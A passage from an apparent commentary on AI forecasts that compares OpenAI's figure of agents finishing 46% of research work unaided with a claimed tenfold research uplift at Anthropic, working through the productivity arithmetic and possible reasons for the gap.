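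OpenAI's data are also a problem for the November forecasts, which did not use time horizons, so most of Naam's argument doesn't apply to them. If agents finish 46% of the work unaided and people do the rest at their old speed, research labour becomes about 1.9 times as productive. Cotra's tenfold uplift at Anthropic would require agents to do 90%. Some of the difference could come from tasks that agents finish with a little help, which OpenAI's figure leaves out, and some from shorter tasks, at which agents succeed more often. If these don't explain the gap, either Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI or the tenfold figure is too high. Anthropic's success rates on its own tasks would help to settle this, and Naam wants the company to publish them in as much detail as OpenAI has.
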